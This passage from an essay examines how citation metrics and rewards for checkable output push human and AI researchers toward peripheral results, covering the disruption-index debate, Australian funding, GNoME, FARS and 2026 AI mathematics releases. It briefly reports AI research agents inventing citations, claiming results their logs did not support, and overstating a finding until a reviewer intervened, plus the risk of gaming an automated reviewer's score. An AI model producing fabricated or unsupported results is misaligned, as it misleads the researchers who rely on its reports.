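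Readers of the post raised two further doubts. One was that replicators might have picked papers that were both famous and suspicious, which could have produced the pattern. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had anticipated this and used only projects with objective rules for selecting papers. Another reader pointed out that a surprising finding is more likely both to be a fluke and to attract attention, so the pattern could arise even if reviewers had not lowered their standards.

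Later evidence is mixed on whether a failed replication reduces citations. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) covers 228 papers and estimates that citations fell by 14 percent on average, with the decline growing over time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only 40 failed replications and one to four years of follow-up data, so they could have missed a slow decline. In economics, *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) finds no effect on citations from critical comments in the *American Economic Review*, even those that identified serious problems.

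In at least one field, sound work attracts more citations than unsound work. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that in systems biology, where researchers publish computer models of living cells, models that other people could reproduce received about 30 percent more citations between 2013 and 2020. Researchers need a model to run before they can build on it, but they can mention a surprising psychology experiment in an introduction without relying on it.

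### The disruption index

Some researchers have tried to learn more from citations by looking at what else the citing authors cite. If they cite a paper but none of the work it built on, the paper may have replaced that work. If they cite both, it has probably added to the older work. The disruption index, or CD index, turns this idea into a number. For the paper in question, researchers sort later papers, usually from the next five years, into three groups:

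- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1, when every later paper counted cites both the paper and at least one of its references, to 1, when every one cites the paper but none of its references.

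Suppose paper P cites two earlier papers, X and Y. Over the next five years, three papers cite P alone, one cites P and X, and two cite Y but not P. The index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.33. Changes to the reference list can alter this dramatically, even though the research in P stays the same:

| Version of the example | F | B | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P cites X and Y | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
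| P also cites a popular methods paper, which 94 other later papers cite | 3 | 1 | 96 | 0.02 |
| A database has lost P's reference list | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The disruption index picks out some work that experts consider disruptive. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited* (2025) describes a survey in which researchers named disruptive papers and papers that developed existing ideas. The disruptive papers had an average index of 0.21, which is in the top 1 percent of all papers. If you picked one paper of each kind at random, the disruptive one would have the higher index about 83 percent of the time. But people asked for examples tend to name clear cases, which are easier to tell apart than ordinary papers.

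Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), which *Nature* published in 2023. They found that the average score had fallen for decades in every broad field, most steeply in the early years. Newspapers reported that science was running out of new ideas, and the finding came up in hearings in the US Congress.

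*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the decline to the case in the last row of the table. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with an index of exactly 1 from a chart in the original study, although the averages included them. In SciSciNet, a free database, nearly all such papers had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues opened 100 of these papers and found references in 93. Missing references were more common in older records, so the early averages were too high. When the team removed every paper with an index of 1, the decline almost disappeared.

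Park and his coauthors replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had opened, 48 were also in Web of Science, the commercial database behind the original result. Web of Science had recorded references for 45 of them, and the original study had excluded the other three. By Park and colleagues' count, a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could match were not research. When they excluded papers without references, average disruptiveness in SciSciNet still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

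This reply is strong on data quality. Removing every paper with the top score, as Holst and colleagues did with the Web of Science data, could also hide a real fall in highly disruptive work, because some important papers really do cite nothing, including Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum entanglement. But percentile points can make a fall look bigger than it is, because most papers have an index near zero and a tiny change moves them past many others. *Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, gives the critics' final title as *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, a weaker claim than in their earlier title.

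The second row of the table would be a problem even with perfect records. Petersen and colleagues argue that longer reference lists increase R and push the average towards zero, however original the research is. After allowing for this and other changes in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, they found a trend too small to matter. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, object that the steepest decline came before 1995. Most of the 105 studies they list report a fall, including some that used the wording of patents or the similarity of car models instead of citations. However, Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the paper's five authors, and those of the 105 studies that use the same method can have the same faults.

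One study on that list suggests a less gloomy reading. The share of papers with a positive index fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Readers would then have to search through more papers to find each highly disruptive one.

Larrègue and Gingras doubt that the index measures innovation. Using data from another study, they found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with a positive index, at 57.5 and 56 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for China. They suspect that researchers in small or poorly funded systems have different referencing habits, or cite local work where others cite internationally known papers.

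A low index doesn't mean a paper is unimportant either. Petersen and colleagues discuss two landmark genetics papers. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA cited 6 works and scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome cited 452 and scores −0.017, though few biologists would call it unimportant. The index is so sensitive to how people write reference lists that a fall in its average doesn't show that scientists are making fewer important discoveries.

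### Averages over whole institutions

Citations work better for comparing large groups of papers than for comparing individual ones. In Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics grade work from each university, and the grades help decide how the government divides research funding. An influential report, *The Metric Tide*, found low agreement between the panels' grades and citation metrics. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (2018), by Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman, argues that the comparison should be between institutions rather than individual papers, and should allow for the uncertainty of peer review. On that basis, metrics agreed quite well with the panels in physics, clinical medicine and public health, and Traag and Waltman think metrics could be an alternative to peer review in those fields.

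Averaging explains much of the improvement. If luck moves each paper's score up or down by about 10 points, independently of the others, the average for 100 papers will be off by only about 1 point. But averaging does not remove an error that affects every paper in the same way. A department that studied only the neglected tropical disease would look weak however many papers an evaluator averaged. And if famous journals influenced panel members, as they seem to have influenced Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki's assessors, the panel's scores could match the metrics because both had the same bias.

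The agreement also comes from a system in which people gave the grades. If citations decided funding, universities would have more reason to pursue them.

### When the count becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Most universities consider citations when they decide on promotions, according to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, and some governments pay universities partly by the number of papers they publish. Researchers can respond by doing more useful work, but they can also cite themselves, split one study into several papers or, when reviewing a paper, ask its authors to cite the reviewer's work.

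Editors can also inflate citation counts. If a journal's last 100 papers have received 200 citations in the relevant period, its impact factor is 2. One review article that cites all 100 would raise it to 3 without making any of them more useful. In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then published impact factors, suspended four Brazilian journals because articles in some of them had cited the others in large numbers. Brazil's government was using impact factors to evaluate graduate programmes, which gave the editors a strong motive to raise them.

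In December 2012, journal editors and publishers met in San Francisco to write the Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which urges funders and universities not to use impact factors to judge individual papers or researchers. One reason it gives is that citations are spread very unevenly across a journal's papers, so a few papers can account for most of the average. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki published their cautious defence of the impact factor months after the declaration appeared.

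The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which started in Europe in 2022, goes further. Its members agree to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review as the central method and numbers as support. They also agree to give up inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Neither DORA nor CoARA rules out looking at citations. A university that follows them might ask candidates for a few papers and an explanation of why each one matters, then have people read the papers. This takes much longer than looking up a number, and a candidate's chances may depend on who does the reading, as they did for authors at NeurIPS.

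## How rewards for checkable output favour peripheral results

AI developers have a stronger reason than universities to reward what they can check quickly. A training run may need scores for millions of answers, and no panel of experts could judge how much each one matters. Rewards for checkable output can steer even honest researchers towards peripheral results, which are correct but do little to answer the most important questions in their field.

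### Paying for the part of a job that employers can measure

A standard economic model of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which begins with an argument about American schools. Supporters of paying teachers according to their students' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests were good and teachers responded strongly to pay.

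In the model, an employee divides effort t among several tasks. The effort costs the employee C(t) and brings the employer a benefit B(t), which the employer may be unable to observe. The employer sees only certain measures of the work, each with some random error, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α on each measure. The employer and employee together gain:

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

The last term is the cost of making pay uncertain. It grows with the employee's dislike of risk (r), the bonus rates (α) and the random errors in the measures (described by Σ). The employer sets the bonus rates to maximize the total, knowing that the employee will choose whichever efforts pay best.

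Suppose a teacher would willingly work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and finds all parts of the job equally tiring, so she doesn't mind if the school asks her to spend 20 hours on test material and 20 on writing. The school then adds a small bonus for test scores but can't measure writing. An hour on test material now pays more than an hour on writing and is no more tiring, so in the model she spends all 40 hours on the tests. A larger bonus might get her to work 45 hours, but she would spend the extra five on the tests too. If writing matters enough, the school should pay a fixed salary and no bonus.

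Real teachers often care about writing for its own sake, so they would probably shift less time away from it. But the general result also holds in less extreme cases. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be on any other task that competes for the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer could give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong bonuses, and the rest to somebody else on a salary.

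Fixed pay works only if people will do useful work without a bonus. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding some of its outputs more than others, has no equivalent of fixed pay, because a system learns nothing from a reward that never varies.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students the answers to a state test. The students' scores were false, like the results of a fabricated experiment. If a teacher instead drills only the tested skills, her students really do learn them. Peripheral results are real in the same way, so stricter checking would not reduce their number.

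### A hundred hours of research

Suppose a researcher has 100 hours and can work on either of two kinds of problem. A peripheral problem takes 5 hours, and she solves it 90 percent of the time. A central problem takes 50 hours, and she solves it 20 percent of the time. The expected number of verified results is the number of attempts times the chance of success:

- peripheral problems: (100 / 5) × 0.9 = 18
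- central problems: (100 / 50) × 0.2 = 0.4

Suppose a researcher can expect to produce 18 verified results by working on peripheral problems, or 0.4 by spending the same time on central ones. If her employer pays for each verified result, she can expect to earn 45 times as much from the peripheral problems. But if a peripheral result is worth 1 to the field and a central one is worth 100, the expected value of her work is 18 on the peripheral problems and 40 on the central ones. Choosing the work that pays more therefore produces less than half the value she could have produced.

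She may also be afraid of ending up with nothing. If she makes two attempts at central problems, both will fail 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), which could leave her without a job even if her employer cares about significance. A funder can spread this risk across many researchers. If a hundred researchers each made two such attempts, they would solve about 40 central problems, although most of the researchers would have nothing to report.

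She would sometimes be right to choose the easier problems. If a central result were worth only 30 peripheral ones, the central problems would yield 12 and the peripheral ones would still yield 18. Central problems are the better choice only when a solution is worth more than 45 peripheral ones. The employer could correct the reward by paying more than 45 times as much for a central result, but somebody would then have to recognise which results were central.

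The example also makes peripheral work look better than it is, because it leaves out two possibilities. The eighteen peripheral results may overlap, in which case their total value is less than 18, and a failed attempt at a central problem may teach other researchers something.

### When central problems become easier

The distortion depends on central problems being harder than peripheral ones. The next table changes only the central problems. The peripheral problems still yield 18 verified results, worth 18 in total.

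| Hours per central problem | Chance of success | Verified results in 100 hours | Total value | Value lost if she chooses peripheral problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 0.4 | 40 | 22 |
| 50 | 90% | 1.8 | 180 | 162 |
| 5 | 20% | 4 | 400 | 382 |
| 5 | 90% | 18 | 1,800 | 1,782 |

In the last row, central problems take no more work than peripheral ones and are as likely to be solved. The researcher earns the same from either kind, so the reward no longer draws her away from important work, and even a slight preference for such work would lead her to choose it. AI systems have already produced proofs that their developers present as solutions to famous problems, so this row may be plausible for parts of mathematics.

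In the middle rows, however, the researcher still gets more verified results from peripheral problems, and the value lost rises from 22 to 162 or 382. An AI system that improves at central problems but remains better at peripheral ones could therefore increase the loss before the distortion disappears. A general increase in speed does not help either. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times faster, the researcher can expect 180 peripheral results or 4 central ones, which is still a ratio of 45 to 1.

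Even when central and peripheral problems are equally easy, somebody has to know which ones are central. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) relays a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao about a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. If people can prompt an AI system with questions of any complexity, they may lose their sense of which questions are hard and which would be useful. The few far-reaching questions would then be harder to identify.

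### What happened when Australia paid for papers

A funding change at Australian universities served as a test of the model on people. According to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, in 1995 the federal government added publications to a funding formula that had used research income and postgraduate numbers. Between 1995 and 2000, each new paper earned its university between $761 and $1,061. Once a paper met the basic requirements for being counted, its quality did not affect the funding.

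Linda Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) reported that Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index had risen by 25 percent in a decade. But its citation impact had fallen from sixth among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place was still widening. Butler attributed the rise in output to the funding formula. The rise in output and decline in quality look like what Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict when universities are paid for output but not for quality.

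But Australia had already fallen to tenth place two years before the formula changed. Unless universities reacted in advance, the new formula could have contributed only to what happened later.

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer runs of data and judged that Butler's main conclusions "are not correct". They found that the quantity and quality of Australian research both rose after the government introduced performance-based funding. Butler replied that they had misunderstood the Australian context.

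Norway later tried to avoid the problem by paying more for publications in more prestigious outlets. One comparison concluded that this had worked better than the Australian formula, but *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argues that the comparison's own evidence supported the opposite conclusion.

One advantage of the Australian case as a test is that the reward changed within a few years while most of the researchers stayed the same, so a sudden change in what they published would be hard to attribute to their ability. Those in the dispute disagree about whether the extra papers were less influential, but nobody argues that they were incorrect. Influence is judged by citations, which are only a rough guide to whether the papers were peripheral. The rise in output is much better established than any fall in quality.

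### Stable crystals that nobody needs

In an early AI example from materials science, Google DeepMind announced in November 2023 that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. It said about 380,000 of them were the most stable, which made them promising candidates for laboratories to make. GNoME proposed structures and predicted their energies with neural networks, then checked them with a standard quantum-mechanical calculation. A structure counted as stable if its calculated energy was low enough that it should not break down into other known compounds. Computers could apply this check on a scale that no laboratory could match. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, so at least some of the predictions were right.

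In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were all of new, credible and useful. Many closely resembled known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium.

A prediction that a promethium compound is stable could be correct and still be peripheral, since hardly anyone could make or use the compound. Other predictions may have been wrong, because the calculations assumed that each kind of atom occupied its own fixed positions, but in many real crystals similar atoms mix at random. A chemist who tried to make one of these predicted compounds might get a disordered material that was already described in textbooks.

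Around the time of the GNoME announcement, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They had chosen the targets partly using DeepMind's data. A group including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the evidence in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms.

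GNoME's results include radioactive compounds because the team chose stability as its target. A simple filter could have removed compounds that nobody would use. The team left out disorder more because of limited ability, since calculating its effects for hundreds of thousands of crystals would have taken far more computation.

### A hundred and sixty-six papers by machine

A more recent test is FARS, a research system from the company Analemma. Its agents think up a hypothesis, plan and run the experiments, and write the whole paper without human help. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a 417-hour run in which the system wrote 166 papers about AI for roughly $1,120 each. They published all the papers instead of a selection, which makes the run much better evidence than a few hand-picked successes.

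Volunteer experts wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. On a scale from 1 to 4, the papers averaged 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. Overall ratings averaged 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 was the threshold for acceptance, and no reviewer rated any paper above 6. Two of the named reviewers had helped to build FARS, so the panel was not fully independent.

FARS's papers scored badly for both soundness and contribution. If most of them had been correct but peripheral, they should have scored well for soundness. Reviewers had access to the code and logs, and in 16.7 percent of reviews they formally flagged an integrity problem, such as an invented citation or a result that the logs didn't support, so those papers failed on correctness. Much more often, in nearly half the reviews, they complained that the experiments used too few datasets or covered too limited a domain.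 Such a paper may have been peripheral because it addressed a narrow question, or unsound because it made a broad claim on thin evidence.

Part of the narrowness came from FARS's instructions. Tang and colleagues wanted each paper to make one small, focused claim, and they limited FARS to experiments it could run automatically, without human annotation and within a fixed computing budget. These limits excluded any study of how doctors use a chatbot, however important the question. But the instructions can't explain why FARS invented citations or failed to support even its small claims. Those failures suggest that its ability was limited.

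The same project also shows the danger of judging papers with an inexpensive automated reviewer. The reviewer gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00 out of 10, while human experts gave the papers they reviewed an average of 3.23. If a company rewarded the system for its automated score, the papers might score higher without experts finding them any better.

### More papers on fewer topics

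Human scientists who use AI may also be moving towards problems where results are easy to get. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. It used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI methods, most of them older than today's chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

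To measure the range of topics, the team turned each paper into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lay close together in an abstract space. They took samples of papers and measured how much of the space each sample covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less than samples of other papers, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines studied.

According to Hao and colleagues, the most likely reason is that AI tools work best where there is plenty of data. How much researchers used AI on a topic was almost unrelated to the topic's earlier popularity or its priority for funding. In the 100-hour example, AI may have cut the hours needed for a data-rich problem while leaving other problems as slow as before. A scientist whose career depends on the number of papers they publish would then have good reason to switch to data-rich problems.

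Hao and colleagues did not test whether the papers were correct. A data-rich topic is also not necessarily peripheral, since doctors have a great deal of data on cancer. The 4.63 percent reduction in range is a modest loss of coverage. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the scientists' success, because productive people may adopt new tools sooner. The gap remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they couldn't fully establish the cause.

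Some evidence points the other way. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI is more novel and receives more citations, though the benefit depends on how scientists adopt it. The two findings are compatible. If ten chemists each try a different new neural network on the same well-known dataset, all ten papers may count as novel although they cover only one topic.

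### Agents that choose their own questions

AI systems that propose research ideas also seem to stay close to what they are given. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents produce 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, each time starting from five recent papers. They used five ways of organising the agents and five language models, and measured the distances between ideas much as Hao and colleagues did. Ideas in the same area were on average 0.554 apart, compared with 0.599 for human papers. The agents' ideas were also closer to the five starting papers than were later human papers that cited those starting papers.

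While 90.4 percent of the ideas included a new method, 10.5 percent included a question that did not appear in the starting papers. It is hard to say how low that is without a matching figure for human papers. Many good scientists also spend most of their time finding better ways to answer existing questions.

Tang and Yang estimated each idea's likely impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. The agents' ideas scored 21 percent lower than the human papers that followed the same starting papers. This estimate is a weak measure of significance, because its correlation with the actual citations of human papers was only 0.155. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five models, matched the human papers on this measure, but its ideas were the most alike. More capable models may therefore propose better ideas without exploring a wider range.

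The agents only proposed studies and nobody carried them out, so correctness can't explain why the proposals stayed near the starting papers. An immediate reward for checkable output isn't a good explanation either, because the instructions asked for novelty, and one set of agents was told to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". The pattern suggests a limit on what the models can do or a habit from their training.

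Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, went further and let an agent choose a question, carry out the study and write the paper. A human set only the broad area, new technology applied to a problem in society. The agent wrote at least a dozen candidate questions in each of five runs and picked one. Two AI models then reviewed the finished papers, scoring them from 1 to 5:

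| Average score | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.6 | 2.0 |

This finding fits the pattern for peripheral results more closely than the FARS scores did. Of the 20 AI reviews, 19 also described the study's main answer as partly predictable from its design. One paper examined how well published temperature forecasts for separate places could show the chance of several places becoming too hot at once. Much of its answer followed from the mathematics of the forecasts, so the paper could be correct but add little to what was already known.

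Another paper had a problem with correctness. Its first draft reported that satellite data helped to match similar wetlands, even though scrambled data had produced changes just as large. An AI reviewer with access to the records noticed this, and the agent changed the conclusion to say that the study had not established any benefit.

The agent had instructions to rank its candidates by impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, all of which are closer to significance than to correctness. But it first had to discard any question that depended on AI judgements that nobody could check against public data. As a result, it kept returning to a few well-documented sources. Four of the five studies used summaries of satellite images that became available in 2025. In one run, the agent dropped its second-ranked idea, which was to test whether software for separating sounds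 preserves faint bird calls, because it could not get the software.

So the rules limited the agent to checkable questions, and the agent then chose rather dull ones. The limit seems to come from demanding checkable output, and the dull choices from the agent's limited ability. With only five runs and no human reviewers, Fujimura could not measure how much each contributed. Earlier runs suggest that the rules matter a great deal. When Fujimura replaced an instruction to work on computer science with a one-sentence hint about problems in society, 14 of the agent's next 15 candidates were about such problems.

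### Telling a bad reward from limited ability

One way to separate the two causes is to assign an agent a central question. If it can answer the question but wouldn't have chosen it, its incentives or instructions are probably at fault. If it can't answer, better incentives won't help much in the short run.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two trials of this kind, in which agents received research questions from people who had written papers themselves. The agents ran hundreds of hours of real experiments on graphics processors without trouble and produced minor findings that interested the reviewers, but they did not substantively answer either question. They tended to commit to unpromising approaches too early, even though the researchers had asked them to spend time exploring first. The agents produced peripheral results even though people had assigned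 them more important questions, so limited ability is the better explanation. It may be incomplete, because training that rewarded the agents for finishing tasks could have taught them to settle on an approach too early.

Rewards also affect which problems AI systems work on. Developers usually choose the problems in a training run, so the system can't swap a hard one for an easy one, but developers have to choose problems whose answers they can check. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, finds that greater autonomy is most credible where a computer can run the work and quickly verify the result, and less credible where evidence arrives slowly or depends on physical experiments. A disease that takes ten years to develop is therefore a poor subject for such a system, however much patients need an answer.

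A direct test would vary the reward while keeping the model the same, and none of these AI studies did that. Researchers could start with two copies of a model and a large set of problems that experts had rated for importance. They would reward one copy for each verified result and the other according to the importance of the problems it solved, then let both choose from new problems. If the first copy chose peripheral problems more often than the second, the difference in reward would be the cause. They would also need to assign both copies some central problems, to find out whether the first could have solved the ones it avoided.

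## Mathematics produced by AI in 2026 and the dispute over its worth

Mathematicians can check correctness more strictly than other researchers can, so their field is a good place to see what is left to judge after a result has been verified. During 2026, AI systems went from solving minor problems to producing claimed proofs of famous ones. Mathematicians disagreed about what the proofs were worth, even when they accepted them as correct.

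### From minor Erdős problems to major ones

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, corrected him. Bloom calls a problem open when he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Two months later Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia produced a few apparently new solutions, all of them minor.

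AI companies and benchmark makers have since tried to grade results by importance. In early 2026 Google DeepMind's mathematicians proposed a scale with five levels: negligible novelty, minor novelty, publishable research, major advances and landmark breakthroughs. They placed none of their own AI results in the top two levels at the time. Epoch AI sorts the problems in one of its collections from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough".

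Requiring answers to be checked in Lean can also affect which problems look solvable. Epoch AI describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep theorem in one line. The Lean version had to prove that theorem from first principles because nobody had yet added it to Lean's library.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem that mathematicians did consider important. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining the argument and why it mattered.

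In August the company announced ten more results. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, discussed two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). One was the first example of a non-sofic group, a group that rearrangements of finite sets cannot closely approximate. Gowers understood the question of whether such groups exist to be one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. The other result concerned joining every pair of points in a set with a line in one of k colours. Six points are enough to force a triangle with all its sides the same colour when there are two colours, and 17 when there are three. The model proved that the number of points required grows faster than any exponential in k, which Gowers had not necessarily expected anyone to prove in his lifetime.

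He also thought that AI was not yet better than people at every part of mathematics. If it were, he reasoned, it would already have produced a great many results because it works so fast. Less than two months later, OpenAI released several hundred results. The release weakens this argument, although a system can be very good at solving problems without being good at posing them.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

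The Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a singularity can form, through a vortex that keeps intensifying. Thousands of AI agents worked on the proof in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently" been solved and that people still had to examine the proof.

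Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI has acknowledged its rivalry with Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it applied its model to the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

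Seeking publicity can counter the tendency to pursue peripheral results. A company that wants headlines has a strong reason to attempt famous problems, even if its model could produce more correct proofs by working on obscure ones. Fame is only a rough proxy for significance, but most of these problems became famous because mathematicians thought they were important.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, apparently the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation. The manuscripts fall into 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs, so the number of separate discoveries is closer to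 372 than to 722.

OpenAI's own staff chose which results to publish, picking those that seemed especially significant to them, according to the Polish technology site CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to release the work. The group said that the batch answered hundreds of open questions, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group did not endorse the findings.

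If each family answered one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9 percent of them. The true rate could be higher, because one family may answer several problems and the staff may have left out correct results that they found dull. It could be lower, because some of the published proofs may be wrong. Readers also can't tell from the selection how many peripheral results the model produced.

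OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says only that the company formalised "many" of the proofs in Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share at about 42 percent of the main results. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives the number as 300. That is 42 percent of the manuscripts but would be 81 percent of the families, so the two reports may be counting different things. Either way, anyone who wanted to rely on a particular result would first have to find out whether Lean had checked it.

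On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719, after someone found a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the original release, but the share with errors could be much higher because experts had hardly begun to read the rest. The three withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a group without Lean proofs.

OpenAI says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper came from giving a single prompt to a single agent. Outsiders could not test this, because the company had released neither the model nor the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until people can replicate them. His doubt is about how OpenAI obtained the proofs.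 The amount of computing does not affect whether a proof is correct, but it matters to anyone trying to predict how many more will follow.

### The results that experts called major

The most striking claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The new manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

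A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a large number N. If the new result is correct, the formula's error is never more than about N^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors, compared with N^(1/2) under the full Riemann hypothesis. For N = 10^80, the bounds are 10^70 and 10^40. The result therefore falls far short of the hypothesis, but no earlier theorem had guaranteed an error below N^c for any fixed c less than 1. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers, wrote that a human who proved it would get "an instant Fields Medal". The result was one of the few that did not follow OpenAI's usual procedure, and people edited the paper to make it easier to read.

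Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, collected this and other reactions. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, picked out a theoretically faster way to multiply matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows. The new method lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. With n = 10,000, that would cut the number of steps by a factor of three if the methods were otherwise equal. But methods of this kind have enormous fixed overhead, and nobody had yet found a case where the new one would run faster in practice.

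Another manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, if P and NP are different, computers cannot efficiently tell almost entirely solvable cases of a certain kind of puzzle from almost entirely unsolvable ones. Computer scientists had already proved many theorems about the limits of approximate computation that hold if the conjecture is true, and a correct proof would remove that condition from all of them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards it for as long as he had known her.

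One person asked two AI models to rank the discoveries of the past three years, and 81 percent of those on one list came from the October release. The list shows little about what mathematicians will come to value, because AI models were ranking AI papers that hardly any human had read.

The experts also reacted within days, before anyone could have checked most of the proofs. But Kontorovich did not need to check the proof to know how much a strip without zeros would matter.

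Unless a large share of the major proofs fail, these results refute the prediction that AI systems rewarded for checkable output will produce only peripheral findings. In the earlier example of the researcher with 100 hours, checkable rewards stopped distorting her choices once central problems were as easy as peripheral ones. The average of three hours per result suggests that some parts of mathematics may be close to that point. But the release tests only half of the prediction, because the model did not choose its own problems. OpenAI gave it the questions and then chose which answers to publish.

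### The Fields medallists' declaration

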